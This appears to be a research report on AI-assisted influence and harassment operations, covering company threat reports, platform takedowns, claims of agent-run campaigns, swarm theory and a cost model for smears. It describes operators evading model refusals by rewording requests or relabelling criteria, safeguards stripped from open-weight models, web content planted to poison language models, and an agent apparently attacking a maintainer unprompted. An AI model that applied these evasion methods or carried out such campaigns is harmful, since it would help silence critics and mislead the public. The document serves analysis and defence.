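In the Emirati operation, the account holder kept a persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Its instruction file repeated the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide across hundreds of sessions. The account holder used Claude to profile 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. The account holder also compiled dossiers on United Nations human rights experts who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan, and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. A front organisation copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published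 human rights reports that the state had written.

The same person wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, with the restriction that neither speech mention the Emirates. Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its summary of trends refers to testimony delivered in a live session, but in the case study the company says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

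Profiling is probably the hardest of these tasks for a provider to police. A lobbyist preparing for a meeting also collects a lawmaker's votes, interests and public statements. These files were part of an influence operation because of their hidden sponsor and intended use, neither of which has to appear in a request to summarise someone's career.

A case from the report's section on hacking comes closer to mass doxxing. One person used Claude to build software that combined leaked databases, including national health identifiers, with material from their own break-ins. The software ran a set of dark-web services where anyone could search by name for people connected to a political movement. AI was used mainly for engineering and wrote no smears, but its work made private information about a very large number of people searchable.

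### OpenAI's cases against Chinese dissidents

The most detailed record of campaigns against named critics is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics and 300 human operators in the user's province alone, with equivalent teams in other provinces.

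Several passages described actions against specific people. Operators had falsely announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, using a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. They had baited another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. They had also published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website. Other passages described hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America.

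OpenAI checked what it could against public evidence. The broadcaster Voice of America had reported in 2023 that fake obituaries of Jie were spreading on the Chinese internet. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, and five accounts imitating him had appeared on the social network Bluesky on a single day in December 2024. The website also existed, and in 2024 OpenAI had linked it to Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network that was Nimmo's example of Category Two. These matches show that someone did what the reports described, but not that this user's colleagues did all of it. OpenAI could not check the story about immigration officials.

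The case is stronger evidence about harassment than about AI agents. None of the matching content that OpenAI found online appeared to come from its models, and some of it dates from 2023. The user described a large bureaucracy with hundreds of staff, in which AI helped with monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork. The case still shows which jobs a state will pay people to do against a single critic, and therefore where cheaper labour would be useful.

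Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, appears in this case and a later one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes one group of users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short comments insulting him. They also tried to harass other Chinese political commentators and posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a former police officer living in the United States to criticise America.

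In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI found that 34 of 36 articles it examined on the institute's website had been copied, some under the names of academics who had not written them. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, researchers said the institute had falsely claimed they were affiliated with it. Such false claims do less harm than a smear, but they can still link a scholar's reputation to propaganda. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotion, and OpenAI's models did not produce the articles.

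### What happened after the models refused

Claude refused the Malaysian operators' requests at several points. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operators negotiated blander wording and kept building towards the same capability.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator asked Claude to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal may have helped, since an accusation without a name is less likely to get a particular person arrested, though the operator could still have added names by hand. The operator also used Claude to score the work of local radio staff. When Claude pointed out that the scoring rewarded political loyalty, the operator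 kept the criteria but gave them neutral labels.

A refusal by OpenAI's ChatGPT did even less to protect the target. In mid-October 2025, it declined to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The draft plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which described a campaign with much the same structure that had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found the campaign's unusual hashtag on several platforms, in posts dating from late October.

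So ChatGPT had refused to plan a smear but had edited paperwork about smears. Editing a report looks like office work. The matplotlib attack was similar in that each step was harmless or permitted. A model that assesses one request at a time will probably miss much of this activity, although in the Takaichi case the paperwork exposed the operation.

Refusals were also uneven. In the June cases, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying. Yet OpenAI reports that a second group of Chinese users generated large batches of comments and articles for purposes that included harassing dissidents. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The second group also asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. It gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

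Almost all the published cases involve people who persisted after a refusal, because someone who gives up leaves no operation for investigators to write about. The cases are therefore not evidence that refusals don't work. Measuring the effect of refusals would require the number of people who asked for such help, were refused and stopped, which neither company gives.

### Why most of the content reached few people

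Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations on the Breakout Scale, and only one, in the Central African Republic, rose above Category Three. An FM radio station created by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, broadcast that operation's material daily. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content.

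These results seem to suggest that AI-written propaganda mostly fails, but early disruption makes them hard to interpret. An operation that a provider stops in its first weeks will have a small audience even if it would have found a larger one later. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could build an authentic audience. But the network was publishing by 11 September 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December onwards, so it had at least eleven weeks to find one, and early disruption probably explains only part of its failure.

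Comparisons within one operation are more informative, because they hold the writer and the model constant. In February's report, OpenAI described users linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of the tweets, each posted by a different account. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but the obvious explanation for the gap is the size of each account's existing audience.

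OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian case in which the operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The same operators' batches of social media comments, however, attracted few likes, views or replies.

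The Russian case in that report is the first that OpenAI has rated Category Five, and it depended heavily on people. The operators ran a fake research centre and recruited staff in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of the centre's published work seems to have been original research by these employees. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

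Michigan Public (2024) quoted Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI increases volume and improves translation but does not solve the main problem, which is distributing content in a way that seems credible. The evidence since then mostly supports him. His argument would be weaker if an agent could cultivate editors or build a trusted account over months. The seven invented journalists may be an early sign of that, although people ran them.

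The ratings are less precise than a six-point scale suggests. Anthropic put the French network in Category Two because it used several platforms but its content did not spread beyond its own accounts. It put the Bangladeshi pipeline in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but reported no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. By Nimmo's definitions, both look like Category Two. OpenAI (2025) revisited an earlier Category Three rating of a Russian operation because that rating was based on claimed partnerships that later turned out to be probably fictional.

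The scale is poor at judging personal attacks because abuse can work even if only the target reads it. The Chinese law enforcement case illustrates this. The user's unit claimed to have made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, with fewer than 150 of those posts receiving more than 300 shares or comments. That is under 0.3%, a poor result for propaganda. But in the same reports, the unit claimed that harassment had made some dissidents post less or stop entirely. OpenAI could not verify this, and Li's and Hui's accounts were still active at the end of November 2025.

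### What the logs leave out

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases of misuse, not typical ones. Nine operations in a report are therefore not evidence of how common such operations are or what share of them target individuals. A rise in the number of published cases could come from more abuse, better detection or a larger investigations team.

The companies also often depend on the operators' own figures. The Malaysian dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. A company selling artificial popularity and an official reporting to a superior both have reason to inflate such numbers. The Chinese status reports deserve particular caution because OpenAI learned of many of the tactics only from someone whose job was to describe them as successes.

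Outside researchers cannot examine the prompts, so they have to trust the companies' reading of them. They can check some of the other evidence, because Anthropic published lists of websites and accounts, and in the Central African case an independent group, All Eyes on Wagner, supplied the original tip and confirmed the identities of people involved. The companies also have reputations to protect. OpenAI's June report concerned posts that attacked data centres and accused OpenAI of losing users' data, so the company was both investigator and target. However, it gave that activity a low rating, Category One, which does not suggest that it was trying to exaggerate the threat.

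When an operator uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported a growing number of such operators, and linked the actor behind one of OpenAI's earlier cases to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Sharing information helps, as when Anthropic found its Kenyan case after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender. But the Bangladeshi operator's image prompts probably went to another company's model, where Anthropic could not trace them.

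Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear in these logs. The Chinese user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and OpenAI learned of this only because the user had shared the paperwork with ChatGPT. The published cases therefore probably over-represent careless operators and those who found a commercial model more convenient. Some capable operators still use commercial models. The Chinese groups in the June report used an American model to criticise American AI, and OpenAI could not say why.

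## What social media platforms and governments have found

Even operators who leave no trace in a provider's logs need accounts on sites such as Facebook, X or TikTok. The platforms can examine those accounts, and governments can sometimes identify the people behind them. In August and September 2026, Meta and The New York Times separately described campaigns that had automated much of their work. In October, Schroeder and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. These findings are largely compatible. A few groups seem to have handed most of the routine steps to agents, but nobody has published proof that agents chose a campaign's direction.

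### The networks that Meta removed

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, describes twelve networks that Meta removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta found that all twelve used generative AI. The company says AI content went from an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators to a nearly standard one within about a year.

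Meta reported finding AI in every network, but it counts anything from a single generated profile photo to automated systems that produce text, images and video. Four of the twelve case descriptions do not mention AI, so outsiders cannot tell where those networks fall in that range.

Meta describes three trends. Some operators now build what it calls "full-stack synthetic personas", with AI-generated profile photos, videos of the same face, biographies and even research articles. Others are experimenting with software that both creates and distributes content. Video has also become common, both in networks linked to Russia and Iran and in commercial ones. A Russian network aimed at Armenian voters kept its invented people looking the same across photos and videos, which would previously have taken a lot of manual work.

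Networks that used more elaborate AI did not attract larger followings. The table compares five of the twelve networks. Its figures add up the followers of each network's Facebook Pages and Instagram accounts, so they may count people more than once if they followed several.

| Network | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers | Ad spending | Use of AI that Meta describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From France and Spain, aimed at France and seven African countries | 38 | 189,600 | $21,400 | None in the case description |
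| From Israel, aimed at eight countries | 1,263 | 280,500 | $100 | Automated comments |
| From Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | 79,400 | Not given | Some of the content |
| From Iran, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 118 | 100,800 | Not given | Images, and videos with invented characters |
| From Russia, promoting the International Burke Institute | 24 | 400 | $6,400 | Full-stack personas |

The network from France and Spain, which Meta linked to freelancers probably working for Russians, used an old method. It attracted real followers with patriotic advertisements that avoided Meta's rules on political ads, then slipped political posts into their feeds. It spent about 11 cents on advertising per follower. The Burke Institute network, which Meta found with information from OpenAI, had the most complete synthetic personas and spent about $16 per follower. Follower counts are a poor measure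 of that operation, though, because it also planted fabricated papers on academic hosting sites, where a few credulous readers might matter more than a large audience.

### Automated comments for hire

The Israeli network is Meta's clearest example of automation. Its operators set up Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and political activists. They also ran clusters of cruder fake accounts, which they connected to an AI company's model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model wrote comments tailored to each of the main accounts' posts, and the fake accounts published them there. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". Such comments can make a post look popular, which can lead a platform to show it to more people.

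Meta concluded that this was an influence-for-hire business, probably with several clients, and the material varied accordingly. It was partisan in Togo and Gabon, hostile to the government in Iran and Angola, and anti-Muslim in France, Britain and Australia. The network created brands to criticise candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections. It also aimed a small group of bots at the New York mayoral campaign. Meta traced the activity to individuals in Israel but did not name a company or any clients.

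About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram. The network's own 1,044 accounts could make up only a tiny part of that total, but Meta does not say how many of the rest belonged to real people. The operators may have bought followers.

This network is closest to the scripted level of autonomy. The model worded each comment to fit the post, which a simple bot could not have done, but nothing in Meta's description suggests that the model chose the countries, the clients' messages or the targets.

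### The New York Times investigation

Agents apparently did more in the campaigns that The New York Times described on 18 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents on freely available Chinese models and used hundreds of these agents to set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents then filled the accounts with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages and interactions.

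*Disturbing and Especially Dangerous* (Edelson, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, added that the operators had removed the models' safeguards. Because the models were open-weight, no company could cut off the operators' access.

Several of the most important claims rest on US officials whom the newspaper's retellings do not name. In The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, these officials are the source for three of them:

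- The campaigns were among the first in which agents on Chinese models handled every stage.
- Developers had altered the models to get round safeguards.
- AI gave the campaigns a scale that genuine users could not have reached.

Anadolu also attributes the first claim to researchers, and limits it to "nearly the entire process". US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers investigated the campaigns, and traced the Iranian and Chinese ones to state-backed groups. A claim about how much an agent decided is hard to check without its instructions and logs, but the officials may well be right, since intelligence agencies have access to information that outsiders don't.

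The investigation also quoted Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who expected campaigns led by agents to become more common, partly because agents can look more like human users. His prediction is a judgement about the technology and adds no evidence about what these particular agents did.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and promoted criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them during the first half of 2026. An Iranian network that Meta reported targeting the United States looks very similar. Its fake accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. The network also ran meme accounts, tagged journalists and politicians, and had about 79,400 followers.

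The two descriptions probably concern the same network, or at least overlapping ones, although neither Meta nor the reports on the newspaper's investigation make the connection. If so, the case looks less dramatic. Meta removed only 35 accounts, which a small team could run by hand, and said that AI had generated some of the content but did not mention agents. Meta could have seen the accounts without seeing the software that ran them, so this omission does not refute the officials. But the claim about agents needs other evidence, because neither the number of accounts nor the size of their following suggests that agents were involved.

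Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* gives some evidence of a wider Iranian effort. The company, which sells intelligence on security threats, judged that AI had almost certainly sped up Iran's production of propaganda and extended its reach. The judgement concerns AI in general rather than AI agents specifically, and would be true even if people had directed every post.

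Anadolu and The Jerusalem Post give almost no detail about the Chinese campaign. Neither reports how many accounts it had or how many people followed them.

### The allegations about IntelEye

The newspaper attributed the two Israeli campaigns to private companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post, the investigation found that IntelEye ran roughly 1,000 AI-powered fake accounts to manipulate political discussion before Israel's elections. Its agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published content for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

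IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the newspaper that the company "does not operate influence campaigns." He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and how to detect such misuse. He said the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them over to autonomous agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success.

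Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but the published evidence does not show whether the company also had a client or a political aim. Even a test on live platforms would have put fake participants into a real election debate.

Sellek's account is useful evidence about autonomy, because he had little reason to exaggerate how badly the agents did. It also shows that the agents did not handle every stage, since IntelEye bought its accounts instead of having agents open them. Accounts are easy enough to buy. Meta, for example, found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably to sell or use later once they looked established. An operator who can buy accounts does not need an agent that can get past a sign-up page. But nine out of ten of IntelEye's accounts did not work, and it is unclear from the reports whether platforms had blocked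 them or the seller had supplied bad ones.

No source equates IntelEye's operation with the Israeli network that Meta removed. Both involve about a thousand accounts and automated comments, but Meta's list of eight target countries does not include Israel, where IntelEye's agents were active.

### Whether autonomous campaigns already exist

Schroeder and colleagues expected mixed operations to come before fully autonomous swarms. In mixed operations, people would supply strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts, and AI would supply volume and translation. Edelson, by contrast, described "completely autonomous" campaigns that no longer needed a human operator.

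Part of this disagreement comes from news outlets changing the wording. Anadolu's "nearly the entire process" became "every stage" in The Jerusalem Post and complete autonomy on ynet. The Jerusalem Post also quoted Meta as saying that automated systems can produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but left out the next words, "per unit of output". The omission changes the meaning, because Meta's full description also fits a fixed script that posts thousands of comments.

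The other part concerns definitions. Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm by five properties, which a system can have to varying degrees. The table compares these properties with what Anadolu and The Jerusalem Post reported about the newspaper's campaigns.

| Property | What it requires | What the two reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicity | Several agents or personas | Hundreds of agents |
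| Coordination | Actions organised around a shared objective | Agents coordinated messages and interactions |
| Persistence | Identities, memories or roles that last | Iranian accounts active for months, but nothing about the agents' memories |
| Adaptation | Changes in response to users, platforms or events | Posts on current events, but no example of a changed tactic |
| Collective agency | Agents divide work and revise tactics with little direction | No example |

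The campaigns clearly had the first property and apparently the second. There is partial evidence for persistence and none for the last two properties. An agent could open an account, write posts and answer comments without human help while still following a plan that people had written. That would be new and worrying, but it would not be a swarm as Schroeder and colleagues use the term, because they were asking who revises the plan. The newspaper's officials were describing how many steps the agents carried out.

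Schroeder and colleagues wrote that the use of small open-weight models on ordinary hardware in coordinated campaigns "remains untested". By then, IntelEye had put agents running on a DeepSeek model in charge of about 1,000 live accounts. This may contradict their claim, depending on the model's size and the machines it ran on, which the two reports do not specify.

"At scale" is equally vague. Meta said it had not yet seen malicious actors, including scammers and hackers, use agentic AI "extensively at scale". The best evidence against a rapid spread comes from *More sophistication, less slop*, a study of Russian and Chinese accounts on X by the American security contractor Two Six Technologies. Between 2024 and 2026, these accounts halved their number of posts. The number of active inauthentic accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, without a major increase. The company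 concluded that operators were probably using AI to improve quality, and that they were not widely using agents to create accounts.

This is consistent with the newspaper having found early exceptions. But Two Six Technologies could count only accounts it had recognised as inauthentic. If agents make fake accounts more convincing, as Crichton expects, the count would miss some of the most successful ones, so a flat count would not rule out growth. The study also does not cover Iran, private companies or other platforms.

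IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts are a significant number by the standards of existing campaigns, equal to between 9% and 20% of the inauthentic accounts that Two Six Technologies counted on X for China or Russia. If a small company can run that many with agents that performed poorly, cost is unlikely to hold back larger operators for long.

It is fair to say that agents automated most of the routine work in the newspaper's campaigns, but saying that agents ran the campaigns goes too far until someone publishes the agents' instructions and logs.

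### Foreign accounts before the 2026 elections

Edelson reported that officials in Washington worried most about agents swaying the US midterm elections in November. The activity that investigators reported in the weeks before the vote looked more familiar. Graphika, a New York company that tracks online networks, found accounts on X, probably linked to China, that posed as American voters and questioned the integrity of elections and the legitimacy of American democracy. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, reported that the accounts closely followed the tactics that Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, used in the 2024 election. China's embassy denied any interference.

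Graphika highlighted four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity that now promoted personas in the style of Donald Trump's supporters. Another account, styled as a blog about Philippine culture, had more than 200,000 followers and posted pro-Chinese and divisive American material. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its original owner had sold it. In either case, the operators would have inherited those followers, so the follower count does not show how persuasive their posts were.

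Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, saw "no chance" that Spamouflage would sway any real political conversation, because it is bad at imitating Americans. He thought it was more effective at suppressing information. Its accounts very often attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora, as part of a wider effort to silence views that Beijing dislikes. OpenAI's Chinese law enforcement case is consistent with his assessment, since the propaganda reached few people but the unit claimed to have silenced some of its critics.

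Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, reported in October that the Russian network Doppelganger was interfering in the Israeli, American and French elections. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026), an Israeli news report in Russian, the network used more than a thousand fake accounts, impersonated leading Israeli and French media, and published about 150,000 posts in three days, or roughly 50 per account per day. Ordinary scheduling software can post at that rate, so the volume is not evidence of AI agents.

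None of these election findings describes an AI agent, but that is weak evidence that none was used. The investigators identified accounts by their history and connections, which would not necessarily reveal what software was writing the posts. The US government may also have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations, according to Jackson and Hendrix's (2026) introduction to an interview with Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

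### What takedown figures can and cannot measure

Platforms have strong evidence about connections between accounts. Meta can see payments, internet addresses and when operators rename their Pages. The operators of one Russian network aimed at Hungary created some Pages months in advance, filled them with legitimate news and then renamed them simultaneously just before the campaign began. Meta could also connect Doppelganger to a newer network run by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, partly because both had outsourced work to the same contractor, which a reader could not have known from a single post.

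Totals of removed accounts are much less informative. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that TikTok's American business had removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and prevented the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts. People make fake accounts for fraud, advertising and other purposes, so the totals do not show how many belonged to influence operations, let alone how many were run by agents. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reported in July that TikTok would test ways to detect accounts posting AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine.

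Removing more fake accounts does not necessarily leave fewer on a platform. Meta (2026) reported under the European Union's disinformation code that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of about 59%. Over the same period, its estimate of fake accounts as a share of daily active users rose from 4% to 5%. Enforcement may have improved while people created fake accounts even faster.

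Published case studies also cover only the networks that somebody found. Meta says that behavioural detection still works against operations that use AI, but the number of networks it missed can't be worked out from the ones it caught. The share that goes undetected is probably larger in some languages than in others. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a shortage of data in many African languages makes automated moderation and the detection of coordinated accounts less reliable there, even if it also makes AI-written propaganda clumsier.

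Evidence from a single platform can also be misleading. When Doppelganger resumed its usual advertisements in late May, Meta noticed that it had dropped Israel as a target. But in October, Alethea found the network impersonating Israeli media. The operators may have changed their minds before the election, or moved that part of the campaign to sites that Meta does not control.

Follower counts do not measure attention, even when a platform has mapped a network completely. Some followers are fake, some never see the posts, and a story can reach many people who follow none of the accounts. Linvill, Warren and their colleagues at Clemson instead tracked how fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, moved through social media and into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. A search is better evidence of attention than a follow because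 someone has to type it, but it does not show whether they believed the story. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

Meta publishes figures for accounts, followers and advertising budgets, but not for how many people a network attacked, which is the most important number for targets. It also does not report what happened to those people. One of its Russian cases included videos meant to influence court proceedings over an Interpol extradition request. The case presumably centred on one person, but Meta does not say who it was, whether the videos attacked or defended them, or whether the court saw the videos.

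## Whether agents can run a campaign by themselves: theory and simulation

Nobody has published proof that agents chose the direction of a real campaign. Researchers have used argument and simulated social networks to study whether they could. The argument that agents make attacks cheap is strong, especially for attacks on private individuals. But to shift mass opinion, agents would have to win an audience, and in most of the simulations they start with one.

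### What a swarm would add to a botnet

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in Science in January, argues that AI swarms are a cause for concern. It is mostly about what swarms could do, and it came out well before the October paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*.

Schroeder and colleagues start from a campaign that people ran by hand. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and later research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think the campaign illustrates how cost and slow human work limited such operations, though they don't call it a complete failure, because the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust. The example could equally support the sceptics, because repeatedly reaching the same 1% is a distribution problem that extra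 labour would not obviously have solved.

Their definition of a swarm is close to the October paper's, and includes the ability to work across platforms. The article expects five advances over older botnets:

- One operator could run thousands of personas that respond to local conversations and synchronise only now and then, which leaves fewer commands to trace.
- Agents could map who follows whom, find receptive communities and write in each community's own idiom.
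- Varied slang, photographs and posting rhythms could defeat detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike.
- Agents could test many versions of a message and spread the winners.
- They could stay in a community around the clock for as long as the operator liked, and shift its language and norms gradually.

Message testing is easy to overrate, because detecting small differences in response takes many views. If 1% of readers respond to one version of a post and 1.2% to another, telling the two apart by the usual statistical standards takes about 43,000 views of each version. Even a difference between 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 views of each. Some of the posts in OpenAI's published cases got fewer than a hundred views. Schroeder and colleagues note that agents would need "sufficient signals", which a campaign with so few readers would hardly provide.

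### False consensus and the other routes to harm

The argument centres on how people use other people's opinions. Agreement among strangers is reasonable evidence for a claim, provided they made up their minds independently.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose a reader thinks the odds that a local builder cheats customers are 1 to 100, and doubles those odds each time someone says the builder does. Ten people with separate experiences would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability from about 1% to about 91%. If one operator controls all ten accounts, the reader has heard from only one person, and the probability should rise to about 2% at most.

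Ten accounts that post the same sentence are easy to recognise as coordinated. A swarm could instead spread the accusation through accounts posing as a retired teacher, an angry customer and a student, in communities that normally disagree. Real people might then repeat it in good faith. Few readers would move as far as 91%, since people usually change their minds only slightly, but they would make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

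Schroeder and colleagues also describe how a swarm could harass a journalist, academic or whistleblower. Thousands of personas could adapt their abuse to the target's responses and also attack people close to the target. The abuse would look like spontaneous public anger, and the target might withdraw from public life before a platform established that it wasn't spontaneous.

Campaigns can also target AI systems themselves. "LLM grooming" means flooding the web with material in the hope that language models will absorb it in training. The article's example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copied its articles across hundreds of domains with poor layouts and few human visitors, apparently so that programs collecting text for AI companies would pick them up. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) reports a newer case, in which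 a marketing firm working for the Israeli government invented an American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, and published more than 100 unsigned reports under its name in little more than a week.

Planted material can also reach chatbots without retraining. On 20 October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published less than two weeks later. The companies could not have trained new models on the video that quickly, so the tools probably found the claims by searching the web.

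Loss of trust is harder to assess. If people come to think that much of what they read online is machine-written, they may dismiss real people as bots, and some operators might welcome exposure because it adds to the confusion. Schroeder and colleagues extend this chain of effects to citizens who doubt courts and electoral commissions so much that they accept postponed elections, though each added step makes the outcome less certain. They present the harms as conditional and mention some factors that could limit them. For example, platforms have a reason to step in because they lose money if users leave, and people may turn back to accountable news outlets.

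### What changes when an attempt costs $2

Agents can make more influence operations worthwhile even if they are not good at running them, because they lower the cost of each attempt. An attempt is worth making when its chance of success is greater than its cost divided by the value of success. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the cost of an attack has fallen from $500 of human labour to $2 of computing.

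| Value of success to the attacker | Chance needed when an attempt costs $500 | Chance needed when it costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Never worth trying | 10% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| $100,000 | 0.5% | 0.002% |

The first row matters most for private individuals. States could already afford to harass prominent critics, and the Chinese user in OpenAI's February report described 300 people doing so in one province. Nearly everyone else was protected because ruining them was not worth the trouble. A rejected applicant, a former partner or an unhappy customer might value a smear at $20, and so would not pay $500 for one even if it were certain to work.

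Lower costs also change how many people are hurt for each success. A $500 budget used to buy one attempt and would now buy 250. If 1 in 100 succeeds, the attacker can expect two or three successes, worth about $2,500. But the attacker also publishes accusations about the other 247 or so people, which may harm them in ways the attacker doesn't count.

The model leaves out the risk of getting caught. Suppose the attacker has a 1% chance of being identified and losing $10,000. That adds an expected $100 to the cost of each attempt, so the chance of success needed to break even on a $1,000 prize becomes 60% at the old price and 10.2% at the new one. That is still a large fall, but 10.2% is far above the 0.2% needed when this risk is ignored. Once labour is nearly free, the risk of being identified makes up almost the whole cost, so a small improvement in tracing attackers would deter more attacks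 than it used to.

Operators still need usable accounts and someone with time to set up the agent. Models probably add little to the cost. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) left open whether propagandists would do better with models built or adapted for the purpose than with general ones. The operators described in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), managed with free general models, though the results were crude.

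All of this assumes that somebody weighs the costs against the benefits. If nobody ordered the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, no one had weighed them, and the price would affect such attacks only indirectly, through the number of agents that people leave running.

### Attention, distribution and trust

In the cost model, cheaper production lowers the cost of an attempt but doesn't raise its chance of success. It may even reduce that chance. If the number of posts rises tenfold and people spend no more time reading, the average post gets a tenth of the attention. A post also has to reach the right people, and they have to trust its apparent author.

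*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes the fullest sceptical case. It reviews the elections of 2023 and 2024 and concludes that generative AI mattered much less than predicted, and much less than politicians' willingness to lie. Simon and Altay expect this to continue, for reasons that mostly predate AI. Audiences have more to read than they can manage, AI-driven targeting has shown limited benefits, and long-standing loyalties and social ties shape how people vote and whom they believe.

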